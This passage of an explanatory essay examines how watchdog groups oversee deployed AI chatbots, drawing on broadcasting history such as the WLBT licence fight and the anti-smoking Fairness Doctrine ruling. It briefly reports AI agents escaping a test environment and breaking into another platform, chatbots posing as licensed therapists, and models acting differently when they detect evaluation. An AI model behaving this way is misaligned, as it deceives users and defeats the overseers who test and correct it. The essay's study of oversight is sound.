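# Civil society watchdogs and the oversight of deployed AI models: lessons from broadcasting and online platforms

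## What watchdog groups do and how they get companies to change

A watchdog group is a non-governmental organisation that monitors companies' conduct and presses them to change. American groups have monitored broadcasters since the 1950s and online platforms since the 2010s, and they now also test artificial intelligence (AI) models, mostly chatbots. In a typical test, staff pose as ordinary users, question the chatbot, record its replies, and take anything alarming to a newspaper, a regulator or a court. They study deployed behaviour, meaning what a model says or does in products that people use, rather than in the developer's tests before release.

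A model may perform differently after release than it did in testing, once people use it in new settings or connect it to other tools such as a web browser (Stein and Dunlop, 2024, *Safe beyond sale*). No exam-style test before release can measure harm to a whole society. Outsiders have done much of the work of finding out what happens after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes civil society as the driver of this monitoring, but with limited capacity and restricted access to what companies know. It is a position paper arguing that governments should take over the lead, so it has a reason to stress the weakness of the present arrangement.

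### Watchdogs and their neighbours

A watchdog group can publish, complain or sue, but it relies on others to act because it lacks a regulator's legal powers. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, used such powers to fine TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

Watchdogs are hard to distinguish from hired auditors, partly because the literature defines "internal" and "external" auditors in different ways. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) classes auditors as internal if they have a contract with the company under review and external if they don't. By that definition, even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire are internal. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) instead classes audit firms, researchers and non-governmental organisations together as external, because none of them is the company's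 own audit team. The contract test is more useful for judging watchdogs, because a contract brings access and money, and both can compromise a critic's independence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for professional third-party auditors, notes that favourable audit evidence could help a company defend itself in a lawsuit. A watchdog's report rarely offers that benefit. Watchdogs may also be only partly independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require an independent evaluator to have the freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional stability to keep going. An advocacy group with a small grant and an ordinary user account may have plenty of freedom but very little testing ability or stability.

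Journalists and academic researchers are external in the same sense as watchdogs and often use the same methods. They differ from watchdogs mostly in their aims. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found the word "accountability" in only 14% of the abstracts of those that examined a product, model or algorithm. Academics tended to measure a bias and publish without demanding a remedy, whereas watchdogs set out to get one. In practice the categories overlap. Birhane and colleagues judged some investigations by The Markup, a news outlet that built its own data-collection tools, to be more thorough and reproducible than some academic papers, and Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, runs campaigns as well as cases.

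### Routes from a finding to a change

A watchdog's cheapest option is to complain to a regulator. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) sent a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. The complaint alleged that Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had enabled chatbot characters to pose as licensed therapists, with made-up licence numbers and false assurances of confidentiality. All of these bodies have some power to compel, but they can choose whether to use it. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop, a news outlet covering federal technology, that the agency does not respond to each report in its consumer complaints database but uses the reports to decide where to investigate. The agency presumably reads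 a coalition's legal filing more closely than a consumer's web form, but it is not obliged to reply.

Watchdogs had a stronger tool in broadcasting. They could file a petition to deny, a formal request that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refuse to grant or renew a station's licence, and the FCC had to rule on it. But a group needed standing, the legal right to bring or join a case before a court or regulator. The long fight over the Mississippi television station WLBT, which began in 1964, was at first about standing.

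A watchdog group that sues can ask a judge to order the defendant to stop. The American Civil Liberties Union won such an order in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, where an injunction halted welfare cuts that Idaho had calculated by algorithm for people with developmental disabilities. That case involved identifiable people who stood to lose money, but a watchdog suing in its own name must show that it was itself injured, which is hard when the harm falls on the public at large.

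A suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 shows how groups try to get round this. Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July and broke into another company's platform. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they say they were injured because the threat forced them to divert resources from other planned work. The remedy is very large for a rather modest injury, and the defendants will probably argue this.

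Because publicity can't compel a company to change, it works by embarrassing the company or by reaching someone who does have power over it. It seems to work fairly often. Birhane and colleagues compared several kinds of auditor and rated journalists' investigations the most effective. Civil society groups also scored well, often through legal action. But the journalism they looked at came from two of the most prominent outlets, so the rating is better evidence of what a very good investigation can achieve than of what an average one does. Their finding that specificity helps applies more widely. An audit that names one product and makes one demand is harder to ignore than a diffuse one because it gives the company something definite to answer.

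Advertisers and business partners can also press a company to change, by taking their money or services elsewhere. They owe the public nothing, though, and will usually weigh the cost of leaving. Pressure from advertisers suited broadcasters and social platforms, which depend on advertising. For a chatbot sold by subscription, the partners who matter are more likely to be the cloud companies that host the model and the businesses that build on it. Stein and colleagues give the examples of Microsoft, which hosted a model by the French developer Mistral, and Duolingo, which built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Investors are another possible audience. Meta set up and pays for an Oversight Board to review its content decisions, and a founding member of the Board proposes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that its annual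 report should go to shareholders. The Board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not, so the Board also needs outside pressure to get those adopted.

Finally, a company may agree to an audit. The best-known form is the civil rights audit, a review of a company's effects on groups protected by discrimination law, usually commissioned and paid for by the company. Unless a court order or settlement sets the terms, the company decides what the auditor sees and what happens after the audit. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its tools and defined the scope itself. HireVue later announced that it would stop using facial analysis. Critics accused it of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings, and Birhane and colleagues note that the announcement came only after the Electronic Privacy Information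 Center, a watchdog group, had filed a formal complaint with the FTC. This timing makes it doubtful that the audit alone led to the change, though it doesn't prove that the complaint did.

### Four questions for judging a campaign

A watchdog campaign can be judged by whether the fault was real, whether the company responded, whether its behaviour changed, whether the change lasted, and whether anyone outside the company verified it. Campaigns tend to look most successful when judged by the company's response, because a response is public and quick. A press release or a promise counts as a response, but it isn't evidence of any of the other points.

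Companies can promise changes without making them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score each company on public evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy a model, was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

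Wang and colleagues scored companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A score of zero therefore means that they found no adequate public evidence, and the company could still have good security that it prefers not to describe. A full score relies on the company's own account. In both cases, an outsider could not tell whether the promise had changed anything, and the White House had created no mechanism to monitor it.

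To answer the third question, somebody has to rerun the same test after the supposed repair. The fourth takes longer to answer, and it is where voluntary measures look weakest. Character.AI restricted minors' access to some features of its chatbots, though no law or order required it to, and then went bankrupt. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Solvent companies also change course. The Oversight Board member writing in Just Security recounts that Anthropic's safety policy included a commitment from 2023 not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place, and that this commitment was almost entirely removed in the February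 2026 revision. The company's chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors racing ahead.

### Broadcasts, platforms and chatbots

A television station sends the same programme to everyone in range. A few volunteers with a recorder can log a week of broadcasts, and if the station disputes the log, other viewers can confirm what they saw. Online platforms are harder to monitor because each user gets a different feed, but a post or advertisement usually has an address that other people can open until somebody deletes it. When a user talks privately with a chatbot, the company that runs the application and the host of the model receive the conversation, but the public can't inspect it, and users have good reasons to want it kept private. Watchdogs can therefore study only the conversations they stage themselves and those that users choose to share.

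Replies can also vary with who the user appears to be, with earlier conversations, and with whether the tester uses the consumer app or the API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model), since the two can have different safeguards. Even identical requests can produce different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to some question in 2% of runs. A tester who makes 50 independent runs still has a 36% chance of missing it (0.98 to the power of 50), and needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking a repair takes many more runs. To distinguish a fall from 4% to 2% from chance at the usual statistical thresholds (5% significance and 80% power), a group needs roughly 1,100 runs before the change and as many after it. With only a few runs, a watchdog can mistake chance for a repair, and a company can dismiss the watchdog's screenshots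 as flukes.

A company can update its model or the model's instructions at any time without telling anyone, so the system that a group retests in June may not be the one it tested in May. Any improvement might be a response to the group's report or a side effect of an update the company had already planned. Chatbot companies in the United States also have no licence to renew, so their critics lack the regular date and forum for objections that broadcasters' critics had when a station applied to the FCC for renewal.

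Some of this would remain difficult even with full access. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) catalogue the problems that practitioners describe. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in the spring of 2025 with federal staff and outside experts, including some from companies that host or deploy models. The report collects views, partly from anonymous and near-verbatim notes, and does not measure how common or severe each problem is. Even so, many of the problems are strikingly basic.

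Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, and that trusted standards for monitoring were missing. Teams lack reliable sets of correct answers to compare with a live system's outputs, so it is hard to tell when a model has got worse. Logs are scattered across many machines. Suppliers release new features faster than staff can work out how to monitor them. One participant remarked that whether the user is a child or a doctor "changes the stakes", but operators may not know who their users are, and finding out conflicts with protecting their privacy. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may act differently in ordinary use. This problem affects a watchdog's tests as much as a developer's, at least when the tests look artificial.

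Rao and colleagues also record less technical obstacles. Monitoring costs money, competition rewards speed, and companies have little incentive to report incidents or share information that could embarrass them. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If that is right, publicity from outside groups already supplies part of what the industry knows about its own failures, though that information is skewed towards failures that make good stories. Participants also noted that third-party evaluations are often one-off, which is a poor fit for a product that keeps changing. They had no settled answer on who should do the monitoring or who could act on the findings.

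## The challenge to the WLBT television licence, 1964–1980

WLBT, the NBC station in Jackson, Mississippi, began broadcasting in 1953. More than 40% of its audience was Black, and it employed no Black people. As Mills recounts in *Changing Channels* (2004), the station carried Sunday services from a white church but none from Black churches. In 1962 its manager, Fred Beard, editorialised against letting James Meredith enrol as the first Black student at the University of Mississippi.

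The Fairness Doctrine, an FCC policy, required broadcasters to cover public controversies and present opposing views. Medgar Evers, who led the NAACP civil rights organisation's work in Mississippi, tried to use it. In 1957 WLBT broadcast a programme on the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, featuring Mississippi's governor, a senator and a congressman, and refused the NAACP time to reply. The FCC rejected the complaint, saying the equal-time law did not apply. In 1959 it added that it did not know what the programme had contained, so it could not say whether the station had been unfair. The agency gave much the same answer in *Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co* (1968), its second decision on WLBT's contested licence. Evers finally got on the air in May 1963, to answer Jackson's mayor, a few weeks before a gunman killed him.

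Everett Parker, a minister and head of the Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ, made sure the next complaint came with a record of what WLBT had broadcast. He trained a group of white Jackson residents, who monitored the station from 1 to 7 March 1964 at some personal risk. WLBT applied to renew its licence the same week. On 15 April the FCC received a ten-page petition to deny the renewal from the church; Aaron Henry, president of the Mississippi NAACP; and the Reverend R.L.T. Smith, who had struggled to buy airtime on WLBT when he ran for Congress. They alleged that the station gave Black people and institutions far less exposure than others, treated them with disrespect, aired only one side of the argument over segregation, and ran too many advertisements.

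### Why the court let viewers in

In 1965 the FCC refused the petitioners standing because it recognised only two kinds of injury, financial loss and electrical interference with a signal, and viewers suffered neither. It then voted 4–2 to renew the licence for one year instead of the usual three, on condition that WLBT obey the Fairness Doctrine, consult civil rights leaders and stop discriminating in its programmes. The FCC conceded that the petition raised serious questions, but thought Jackson needed a working station during a racial crisis. Henry Geller, the FCC lawyer who drafted the opinion, had argued for a hearing and later called the reasoning "really totally wrong".

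The church appealed. Judge Warren Burger, who later became chief justice, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), which gave audiences a place in licensing cases. He reasoned that courts granted standing in broadcasting law so that somebody with a reason to object could defend the public's interest, not to protect private interests. Yet the FCC's rule let a manufacturer contest a licence even if it competed with the station's owner only in selling appliances, while excluding the people who watched the station. Courts had already let margarine buyers and bus passengers challenge official decisions that affected them, and Burger saw no reason to treat viewers worse.

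The FCC replied that it represented the public itself. Burger pointed out that the agency admitted it could not monitor thousands of stations, and that nine years of complaints about WLBT had had little effect on it. He thought that without viewers there might be nobody to object, since rival stations might prefer a weak competitor or hope for the same leniency when their own licences came up for renewal. He expected the cost of litigation to keep the feared "host of parties" from swamping the agency, and he left the FCC free to make rules about which groups were responsible and representative enough to take part. He held that at least one of the petitioners must have standing, but did not say which.

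Burger also ordered a hearing. The law allowed the FCC to renew a licence without one only if it could find that renewal would serve the public interest. The FCC had found only that renewal would serve the public interest if WLBT changed, and there was little reason to expect a change because WLBT had denied doing anything wrong. Burger compared the FCC's plan to posting a wolf to guard sheep in the hope that the wolf would reform. He wrote that an applicant for renewal must "run on his record".

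### The burden of proof

For the new hearing, the FCC put the burden of proof on the challengers for two issues: whether WLBT had aired conflicting views, and whether it had given Black viewers fair use of its facilities. The side with the burden loses when evidence is thin, and evidence about three years of old broadcasts usually is. Commissioner Kenneth Cox objected to this. A viewer could testify that he had heard the segregationist side and that the station had refused him a reply, but he could not prove that no reply had aired while he wasn't watching. The station could settle the point from its logs. The challengers went back to the court, which declined to step in because it assumed the FCC meant only that they had to produce some evidence first.

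Jay Kyle, the FCC examiner who held the hearing in Jackson in May 1967, ignored the court's ruling. For example, one witness, the Reverend Edwin King, had telephoned WLBT after it cut away from an NBC documentary just as a sit-in at Jackson's Woolworth's appeared. The man who answered confirmed that the station had done it on purpose, but would not give his name. Kyle struck the man's answer from the record because King could not identify him.

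Kyle called the monitoring study "worthless". In its 1968 decision the FCC agreed that the study had little value. It described the main exhibits as a list of local programmes and a summary of selected ones, which did not show whether WLBT had met Black viewers' needs. The criticism had some merit, since one week out of about 156 is a small sample and a list of programmes reveals little about their content. But Cox and his fellow commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who dissented, noted that the FCC itself judged stations on a single "composite week" of logs, which generally did not describe programme content. WLBT could have used its own logs to show that the monitored week was untypical. According to the challengers, Black people had appeared more often in that week than over the licence period as a whole.

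The study mattered less as proof than this quarrel suggests, because even the majority accepted that Black participation had been "limited", and the dissenters thought other evidence had already established this. The study probably helped most earlier, when the church filed its petition. The law required a petition to contain specific allegations of fact, and a week of notes made the charges much harder to dismiss than Evers's letters had been. The church's persistence mattered too. Burger thought that without the petitioners, the FCC would probably have renewed the licence routinely.

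In 1968 the FCC voted 5–2 for a full renewal. It found one proven breach of the Fairness Doctrine, a run of unanswered advertisements in 1962 for the segregationist Citizens' Council, although the dissenters counted at least five breaches in the FCC's own 1965 decision. It also gave WLBT credit for improvements since the petition. The station had replaced Beard, hired Black announcers and added Black religious programmes. The FCC thanked the church, saying the improvement was "due in no small part" to the challengers.

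Cox and Johnson, who dissented, were less impressed by the improvements. WLBT had set up a committee that included Black leaders, but in three years it had never met. They also thought it wrong to count the improvements, whatever their value, because a station that could save its licence by reforming after a challenge had no reason to behave well before one.

In *Office of Commun. of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969), the D.C. Circuit reversed the renewal. Burger complained that Kyle had treated the challengers as plaintiffs in a private lawsuit. He compared them instead to witnesses who bring evidence of a crime to the police, and said the FCC had a duty to investigate their evidence. The FCC often said it could not monitor stations, so he found it hard to understand why it would dismiss a week of monitoring done at no public expense. The court put the burden of proof on the station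 and told the FCC to invite new applicants for the channel.

### What changed at the station

The larger changes came after the FCC handed WLBT to Communications Improvement, Inc., a company with a racially integrated board, to run while it chose a permanent owner. The board wanted more Black staff, an integrated children's programme, more balanced news and a continued profit. It hired William Dilday, whom Mills describes as the country's first Black station manager. His reporters covered stories that the station had ignored, and WLBT won a Peabody award for exposing a state legislator's conflicts of interest. Mills relies largely on interviews and documents and has no second week of monitored broadcasts to compare with the one from 1964, but the station's management and staff clearly changed.

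Choosing the owner took another decade. Five groups competed for the licence, each looking for damaging facts about the others, until the main contenders agreed to merge. The merged group, which was majority Black-owned, won the licence in December 1979 and took over in 1980, with Aaron Henry as chairman. The station stayed majority Black-owned until 2000, when it merged with a chain. Its chief executive said the station could no longer compete with larger groups for programmes and advertising.

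The fault was real, and behaviour changed for about twenty years. The challenge took nearly sixteen years, two appeals court rulings and a church willing to pay for the litigation.

### What later petitions achieved

Other groups quickly took up the new right. *Reluctant Regulators* (1978) gives the best count. It is by Cole, a former FCC consultant on licence renewals, and Oettinger, who had covered the agency for the trade press. Groups filed two petitions to deny renewal in the year to June 1969, then 15, 38 and 68 in the following three years, and another 237 between July 1972 and May 1977. Black organisations filed most of the petitions at first, but by 1977 women's groups were filing almost as many.

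At most 20 of those 360 petitions (under 6%) led to a hearing. Only one licensee lost a renewal as a result, the Alabama Educational Television Commission, which ran eight public stations and had dropped programmes made for Black viewers. The FCC still let it run the stations temporarily and reapply for the licences. The count slightly understates the damage to broadcasters, since a station in Selma, Alabama, gave up its licence rather than face a hearing, and some cases were still open in 1977. But the FCC could take licences away. *Citizens' Groups and Broadcasting* (Guimary, 1975) reports an FCC official's estimate that about 90 had been lost since 1960, for various reasons.

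Challengers needed specific facts to get a hearing, but before a hearing they could not question a station's staff under oath or demand its records. Their choice of figures could also lose them the case. When sixteen Black community leaders challenged WMAL-TV in Washington in 1969, they compared the station's workforce, which was 7% Black, with the city's population, which was 70% Black. The appeals court preferred to use the population of the metropolitan area, which was about 24% Black, and ruled that 7% fell within a "zone of reasonableness".

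In Albuquerque, a Mexican-American coalition challenged KOB-TV in 1971. The FCC lawyer who read the file drafted an order for a hearing. His superiors replaced it with one rejecting the petition, and the commissioners approved that order without knowing about the first draft. On appeal, a more experienced lawyer calculated from the station's own application that it had given at most 0.05% of a year's airtime to the problems of 40% of its audience. The coalition lost, at least in part because the court refused to consider this figure, which the original petition had not included. The head of the FCC's renewals division later told Cole that there would have been a hearing if the appeal lawyer had filed the original petition.

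Stations could also improve their record after a petition was filed, as WLBT had tried to do. WTVR-TV in Richmond, Virginia, had one part-time Black employee among 68 staff during its licence term. The FCC renewed its licence in 1975, relying on the station's later hiring. In 1977 the appeals court overturned that decision and ordered a hearing, the first time since WLBT that it had done so for a citizens' petition. When a station improved late, the watchdog group often got the behaviour it had asked for but lost a ruling that might have deterred other stations.

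Petitions still frightened stations because defending a licence was slow and expensive. WMAL said it had spent $400,000. This was far above the average, and citizens' groups thought it was inflated. One study found that petitions settled between 1969 and early 1973 took 18 months on average. Broadcasters wanted licences to run for five years instead of three, and in December 1972 the Nixon White House proposed a bill to make that change and limit challenges.

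### Agreements and the question of payment

Most groups wanted better programmes and more jobs, which a station could provide without the FCC's involvement. *Citizen Participation in Broadcast Licensing Before the FCC*, a study for the RAND Corporation (Grundfest, 1976), describes three avenues open to citizens: direct contact with broadcasters, FCC rule-making and licensing cases. In practice these overlapped, because a petition gave the station a reason to talk to the group that filed it.

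KTAL-TV in Texarkana, Texas, provided the model. In January 1969 twelve local groups, backed by the United Church of Christ, petitioned against the renewal of its licence. Some objected to its neglect of Black viewers. Others, including the Junior Chamber of Commerce, were angry that it had moved studio facilities to Shreveport, Louisiana. About five months later the station promised, among many other things, to employ at least two full-time Black reporters, to consult community leaders every month, and not to drop network programmes of special interest to minorities without consulting them first. The groups withdrew their petition, and the FCC renewed the licence against the advice of its own staff, who wanted a hearing. Johnson expressed doubt at the time, because a licence concerned everyone in the area and satisfying one set of protesters did not prove that the station had served the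 public.

Nobody knows how many petitions ended this way. Stations did not have to file their agreements, and some never put them in writing. When FCC staff wrote a policy on these agreements, the "master list" they used consisted of Cole's own notes from the trade press. Some of the known deals were large. In 1970 Capital Cities Broadcasting, which was buying stations for $110 million and needed to avoid a long delay, promised $1 million over three years for programmes reflecting minority views. The trade magazine *Broadcasting* called the deal both a "shakedown" and "probably a prudent investment".

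KTAL had also agreed to pay the challengers' costs of $15,137. In 1970 the FCC voted 4–3 to forbid this and similar payments. According to *Reimbursement of Public Intervenors*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, the majority feared that opportunists might file flimsy petitions to collect fees and that a group might accept weaker terms in exchange for its expenses. In 1972 the appeals court rejected the ban because the FCC already allowed such payments in some disputes between rival applicants and had not explained why citizens' groups were more likely to abuse them. The ruling, which covered only voluntary payments, allowed stations to reimburse "legitimate and prudent" expenses when the settlement served the public interest. The FCC then approved the KTAL payment.

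There is a little evidence for both fears. Storer Broadcasting claimed that a public relations firm had offered to keep petitions away for $2,000 a month, and a Washington lawyer told Cole of a man who would drop a petition in return for alligator shoes. Both stories describe extortion, which a cap on legitimate expenses would not have permitted.

The case of WSNT, a radio station in Sandersville, Georgia, is more troubling. The charges of racial discrimination against it were so serious that the FCC ordered a hearing, the first time it had done so on a citizens' petition without a court order. The two sides then settled, and the station kept its licence. It broke some of its promises and admitted this in its next application. The challengers did not ask the FCC to act, and Cole and Oettinger suggest that they may have held back because they were still trying to recover $1,931.60 in legal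 expenses. If so, a very small sum was enough to cause company capture, in which a watchdog loses its independence because it relies on the company it monitors. The FCC had no system for checking whether stations kept their agreements, so when the challengers did not complain, nobody else was likely to enforce this one.

Agreements also raised the question of who represented the public. When WXYZ in Detroit promised the National Organization for Women airtime and an advisory council, antifeminist groups protested that one faction was gaining control of a public channel. In December 1975 the FCC said that stations could make agreements but could not sign away responsibility for their programmes or their freedom to change course. Some citizens' groups thought this made broadcasters warier of putting promises in writing.

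### Deregulation

A petition to deny works best when a group can point to a rule that the station has broken. Challengers in the 1970s relied mostly on the Fairness Doctrine and other duties to serve the whole community, and on the equal employment rules that the FCC adopted after the church asked for them. Both sets of rules weakened over time. The Supreme Court had upheld the Fairness Doctrine in 1969, and campaigners had used it to put health warnings beside cigarette advertisements, but support for regulation declined during the 1970s and fell further under President Reagan. In 1985 the FCC said it believed the doctrine was unconstitutional and asked Congress to repeal it. Congress would not, so the FCC voted to drop it in 1987. Federal courts later set aside the modest employment rules that remained.

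Mills writes that by 2004 deregulation had reduced the public's opportunities to take part in FCC matters, and that the movement that grew out of the WLBT case had waned. The 1966 ruling gave viewers a way to hold a station to its legal duties, but it did not prevent the FCC and the courts from removing those duties.

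## Complaints about cigarette advertising and children's television

A petition to deny put a station's whole licence at risk, but under the Fairness Doctrine a viewer could also make the smaller request of airtime to answer a view the station had broadcast. In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, asked WCBS-TV in New York for free airtime to answer its cigarette commercials. As the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), he argued that commercials full of youthful, virile or sophisticated smokers expressed the view that smoking was "a necessary part of a rich full life", and that this was one side of a public controversy. He did not accuse the commercials of making false health claims.

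WCBS replied that it had covered smoking and health in several news programmes and had recently run five free announcements from the American Cancer Society. It also doubted that the doctrine applied to advertisements. Banzhaf forwarded the letters to the FCC with a complaint. Nobody disputed what the cigarette commercials showed, and WCBS had itself listed its broadcasts on the other side, so Banzhaf, unlike Medgar Evers in 1959, did not have to prove what the station had aired.

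The National Cancer Institute's *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Influence Tobacco Control Media Interventions* (2020) credits the complaint to the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. But Banzhaf founded that group after the complaint, and the court's account names only him.

### The cigarette ruling

On 2 June 1967 the FCC agreed with Banzhaf and required stations that carried cigarette advertising to give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking. It refused to require equal time and let each station choose the content and schedule, suggesting that a number of public service announcements each week might be enough. It limited the ruling to cigarettes because government reports and Congress had recognised that their normal use could endanger millions of people. Broadcasters asked the FCC to reconsider, but it confirmed the ruling that September in *Applicability of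 the Fairness Doctrine to Cigarette Advertising* (1967).

Broadcasters, the Tobacco Institute and the cigarette manufacturers then challenged the FCC's decision in the D.C. Circuit, as did Banzhaf, who still wanted equal time. Chief Judge David Bazelon upheld the FCC against all of them. The manufacturers argued that Congress had already ruled out the FCC's action in 1965, when it required a warning on every packet and barred regulators from requiring health statements in the advertisements of companies that complied. Bazelon answered that the FCC had not required anyone to put anything in an advertisement.

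Bazelon found it harder to decide whether the FCC could tell stations what to broadcast. He thought "the public interest" was too vague to justify such an order by itself. Public health was more definite, and the FCC had relied on the Surgeon General and Congress for the medical evidence instead of judging it alone. On free speech, he reasoned that the ruling banned nothing and that only one side of the debate had the money to buy airtime day after day. He doubted that a man who hears "a hundred 'yeses' for each 'no'" is adequately informed when the odds heavily favor "no".

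Bazelon warned that he was not permitting the FCC to search the airwaves for other offensive material. This narrow reasoning helped the ruling survive but gave other campaigners little precedent to rely on. Some tried to extend the ruling to products such as cars, and in 1974 the FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising.

### What the messages did to smoking

Stations did not have to follow a fixed ratio, but they commonly ran about one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. The airtime was free, and health groups could not have afforded anything close to it. The National Cancer Institute values it at nearly $200 million between 1967 and 1971, in 1970 dollars.

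Cigarette consumption per adult fell in every year that the messages ran. Economists tried to work out how much of the fall the messages had caused, mostly by using statistical regression to check whether annual consumption per adult was lower in those years than price and other factors would predict. In 1972 J.L. Hamilton estimated that the messages had reduced consumption by 531 cigarettes per person per year, while cigarette advertising had raised it by 95.

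There were three commercials for each message, so Hamilton's figures imply that one message was about 17 times as powerful as one commercial. That is possible, since cigarette companies advertised largely to win smokers from each other. But he may have credited the messages with a fall in consumption that had other causes. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews the later estimates, which range from a small effect to a 14% reduction in consumption. Ippolito, Murphy and Sant, economists at the FTC, found no separate effect. They attributed the whole fall to a delayed reaction to the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964.

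The annual figures cannot settle this disagreement. Most of these studies represented the messages with an on-off variable, which also picked up the effects of anything else the economists had not measured in those years. Packets had carried warnings since 1966, and the health risks were in the news. The real price of cigarettes also rose every year from 1964 to 1972, but economists could allow for that.

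Lewit, Coate and Grossman (1981), in *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking*, used better data, from a federal health survey that interviewed young people aged 12 to 17 without their parents present between March 1966 and March 1970. The smoking rate was 14.6% among the 1,814 respondents they studied who were interviewed before the anti-smoking messages began, and 12.4% among the 3,494 interviewed afterwards. After allowing for cigarette prices, family background and other differences, they estimated that the rate was 3.0 percentage points lower during the message period.

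The effect was largest in the first year, at 5.2 percentage points, or more than a third of the earlier rate. The Surgeon General's chapter gives this as a 5.2% decrease, which makes it sound much smaller. The estimates for the second and third years were 2.1 and 2.6 points, too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The messages had little or no effect on the average number of cigarettes the young people smoked.

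Lewit and colleagues also found that, before the messages, each extra hour of television was associated with a 1.1-point higher probability of smoking. During the message period the figure was 0.3 points, as one would expect if the messages were offsetting the commercials. This is better evidence than a fall in the overall smoking rate, but teenagers choose how much television they watch, and heavy viewers may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure. *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?* avoids that problem and supports the view that television itself affected decisions to smoke, but it studies television in general, not these messages.

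Two weaknesses remain. The survey team visited different parts of the country at different times, so the "before" and "after" groups lived in different places, and the researchers could adjust only for region and town size. They also had too few years of data to estimate the underlying trend. They thought teenage smoking would have risen without the messages. If so, their figures understate the effect. The messages probably did reduce smoking, at least at first, but nobody has established by how much.

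### How the advertising ban ended the messages

In 1969 the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. Congress passed a ban in April 1970 that took effect on 2 January 1971. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, the cigarette companies were willing by 1970 to withdraw their commercials, provided the anti-smoking messages stopped too. Broadcasters, who stood to lose the revenue, challenged the ban in court and lost in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971).

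The ban on cigarette commercials also removed most of the anti-smoking messages, as the companies had wanted. Stations had to give time to the anti-smoking side only because they carried cigarette commercials, so the obligation ended when the commercials did. Stations could still run the messages as a public service, but Lewit and colleagues report that the number fell by almost 80% from its 1969 level, and that stations often showed the rest when few young people were watching. Cigarette companies moved their money to magazines, billboards and sports sponsorship, where no fairness rule applied. By the mid-1970s they were spending more on advertising than before the ban, even after adjusting for inflation. The United States did not have systematic national anti-smoking advertising again until 2000.

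Hamilton concluded that the ban had increased smoking, because the anti-smoking messages it removed had deterred smoking more than the commercials had encouraged it. But Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that the ban reduced smoking by weakening competition between manufacturers, which raised prices. Lewit and colleagues projected a small further fall in teenage smoking, and judged the ban neither better nor worse than the messages. None of the early studies could measure the effect on a generation of growing up without cigarette commercials, which may have been the ban's main benefit.

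Banzhaf's complaint therefore changed what stations broadcast for three and a half years. His opponents never overturned the ruling, but Congress made it irrelevant with a measure that health authorities welcomed.

### Twenty years to get a rule on children's programmes

Unlike Banzhaf, who could cite an existing rule, Action for Children's Television (ACT) had to persuade the FCC to make one. Peggy Charren and other parents founded ACT in Massachusetts in 1968. In 1970 it asked the FCC to ban commercials from children's programmes and to require every station to air 14 hours of such programmes a week. The FCC responded in 1974 with a policy statement that urged stations to do more for children but set no quota.

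In 1984 the FCC dropped its limits on advertising to children. Action for Children's Television sued, and in 1987 an appeals court told the agency to justify the change. President Reagan vetoed a children's television bill in 1988. The following April a House subcommittee held a hearing on a new bill to restore the limits and enforce stations' duty to educate children (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Children's Television*, 1989).

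The Children's Television Act of 1990 capped advertising in children's programmes at 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. It also made educational programming a criterion for renewing a station's licence but, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lawmakers Push New Rules for Children's TV*, set no minimum amount. Action for Children's Television closed in 1992, leaving others to check that stations complied.

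### Comparing the label with the programme

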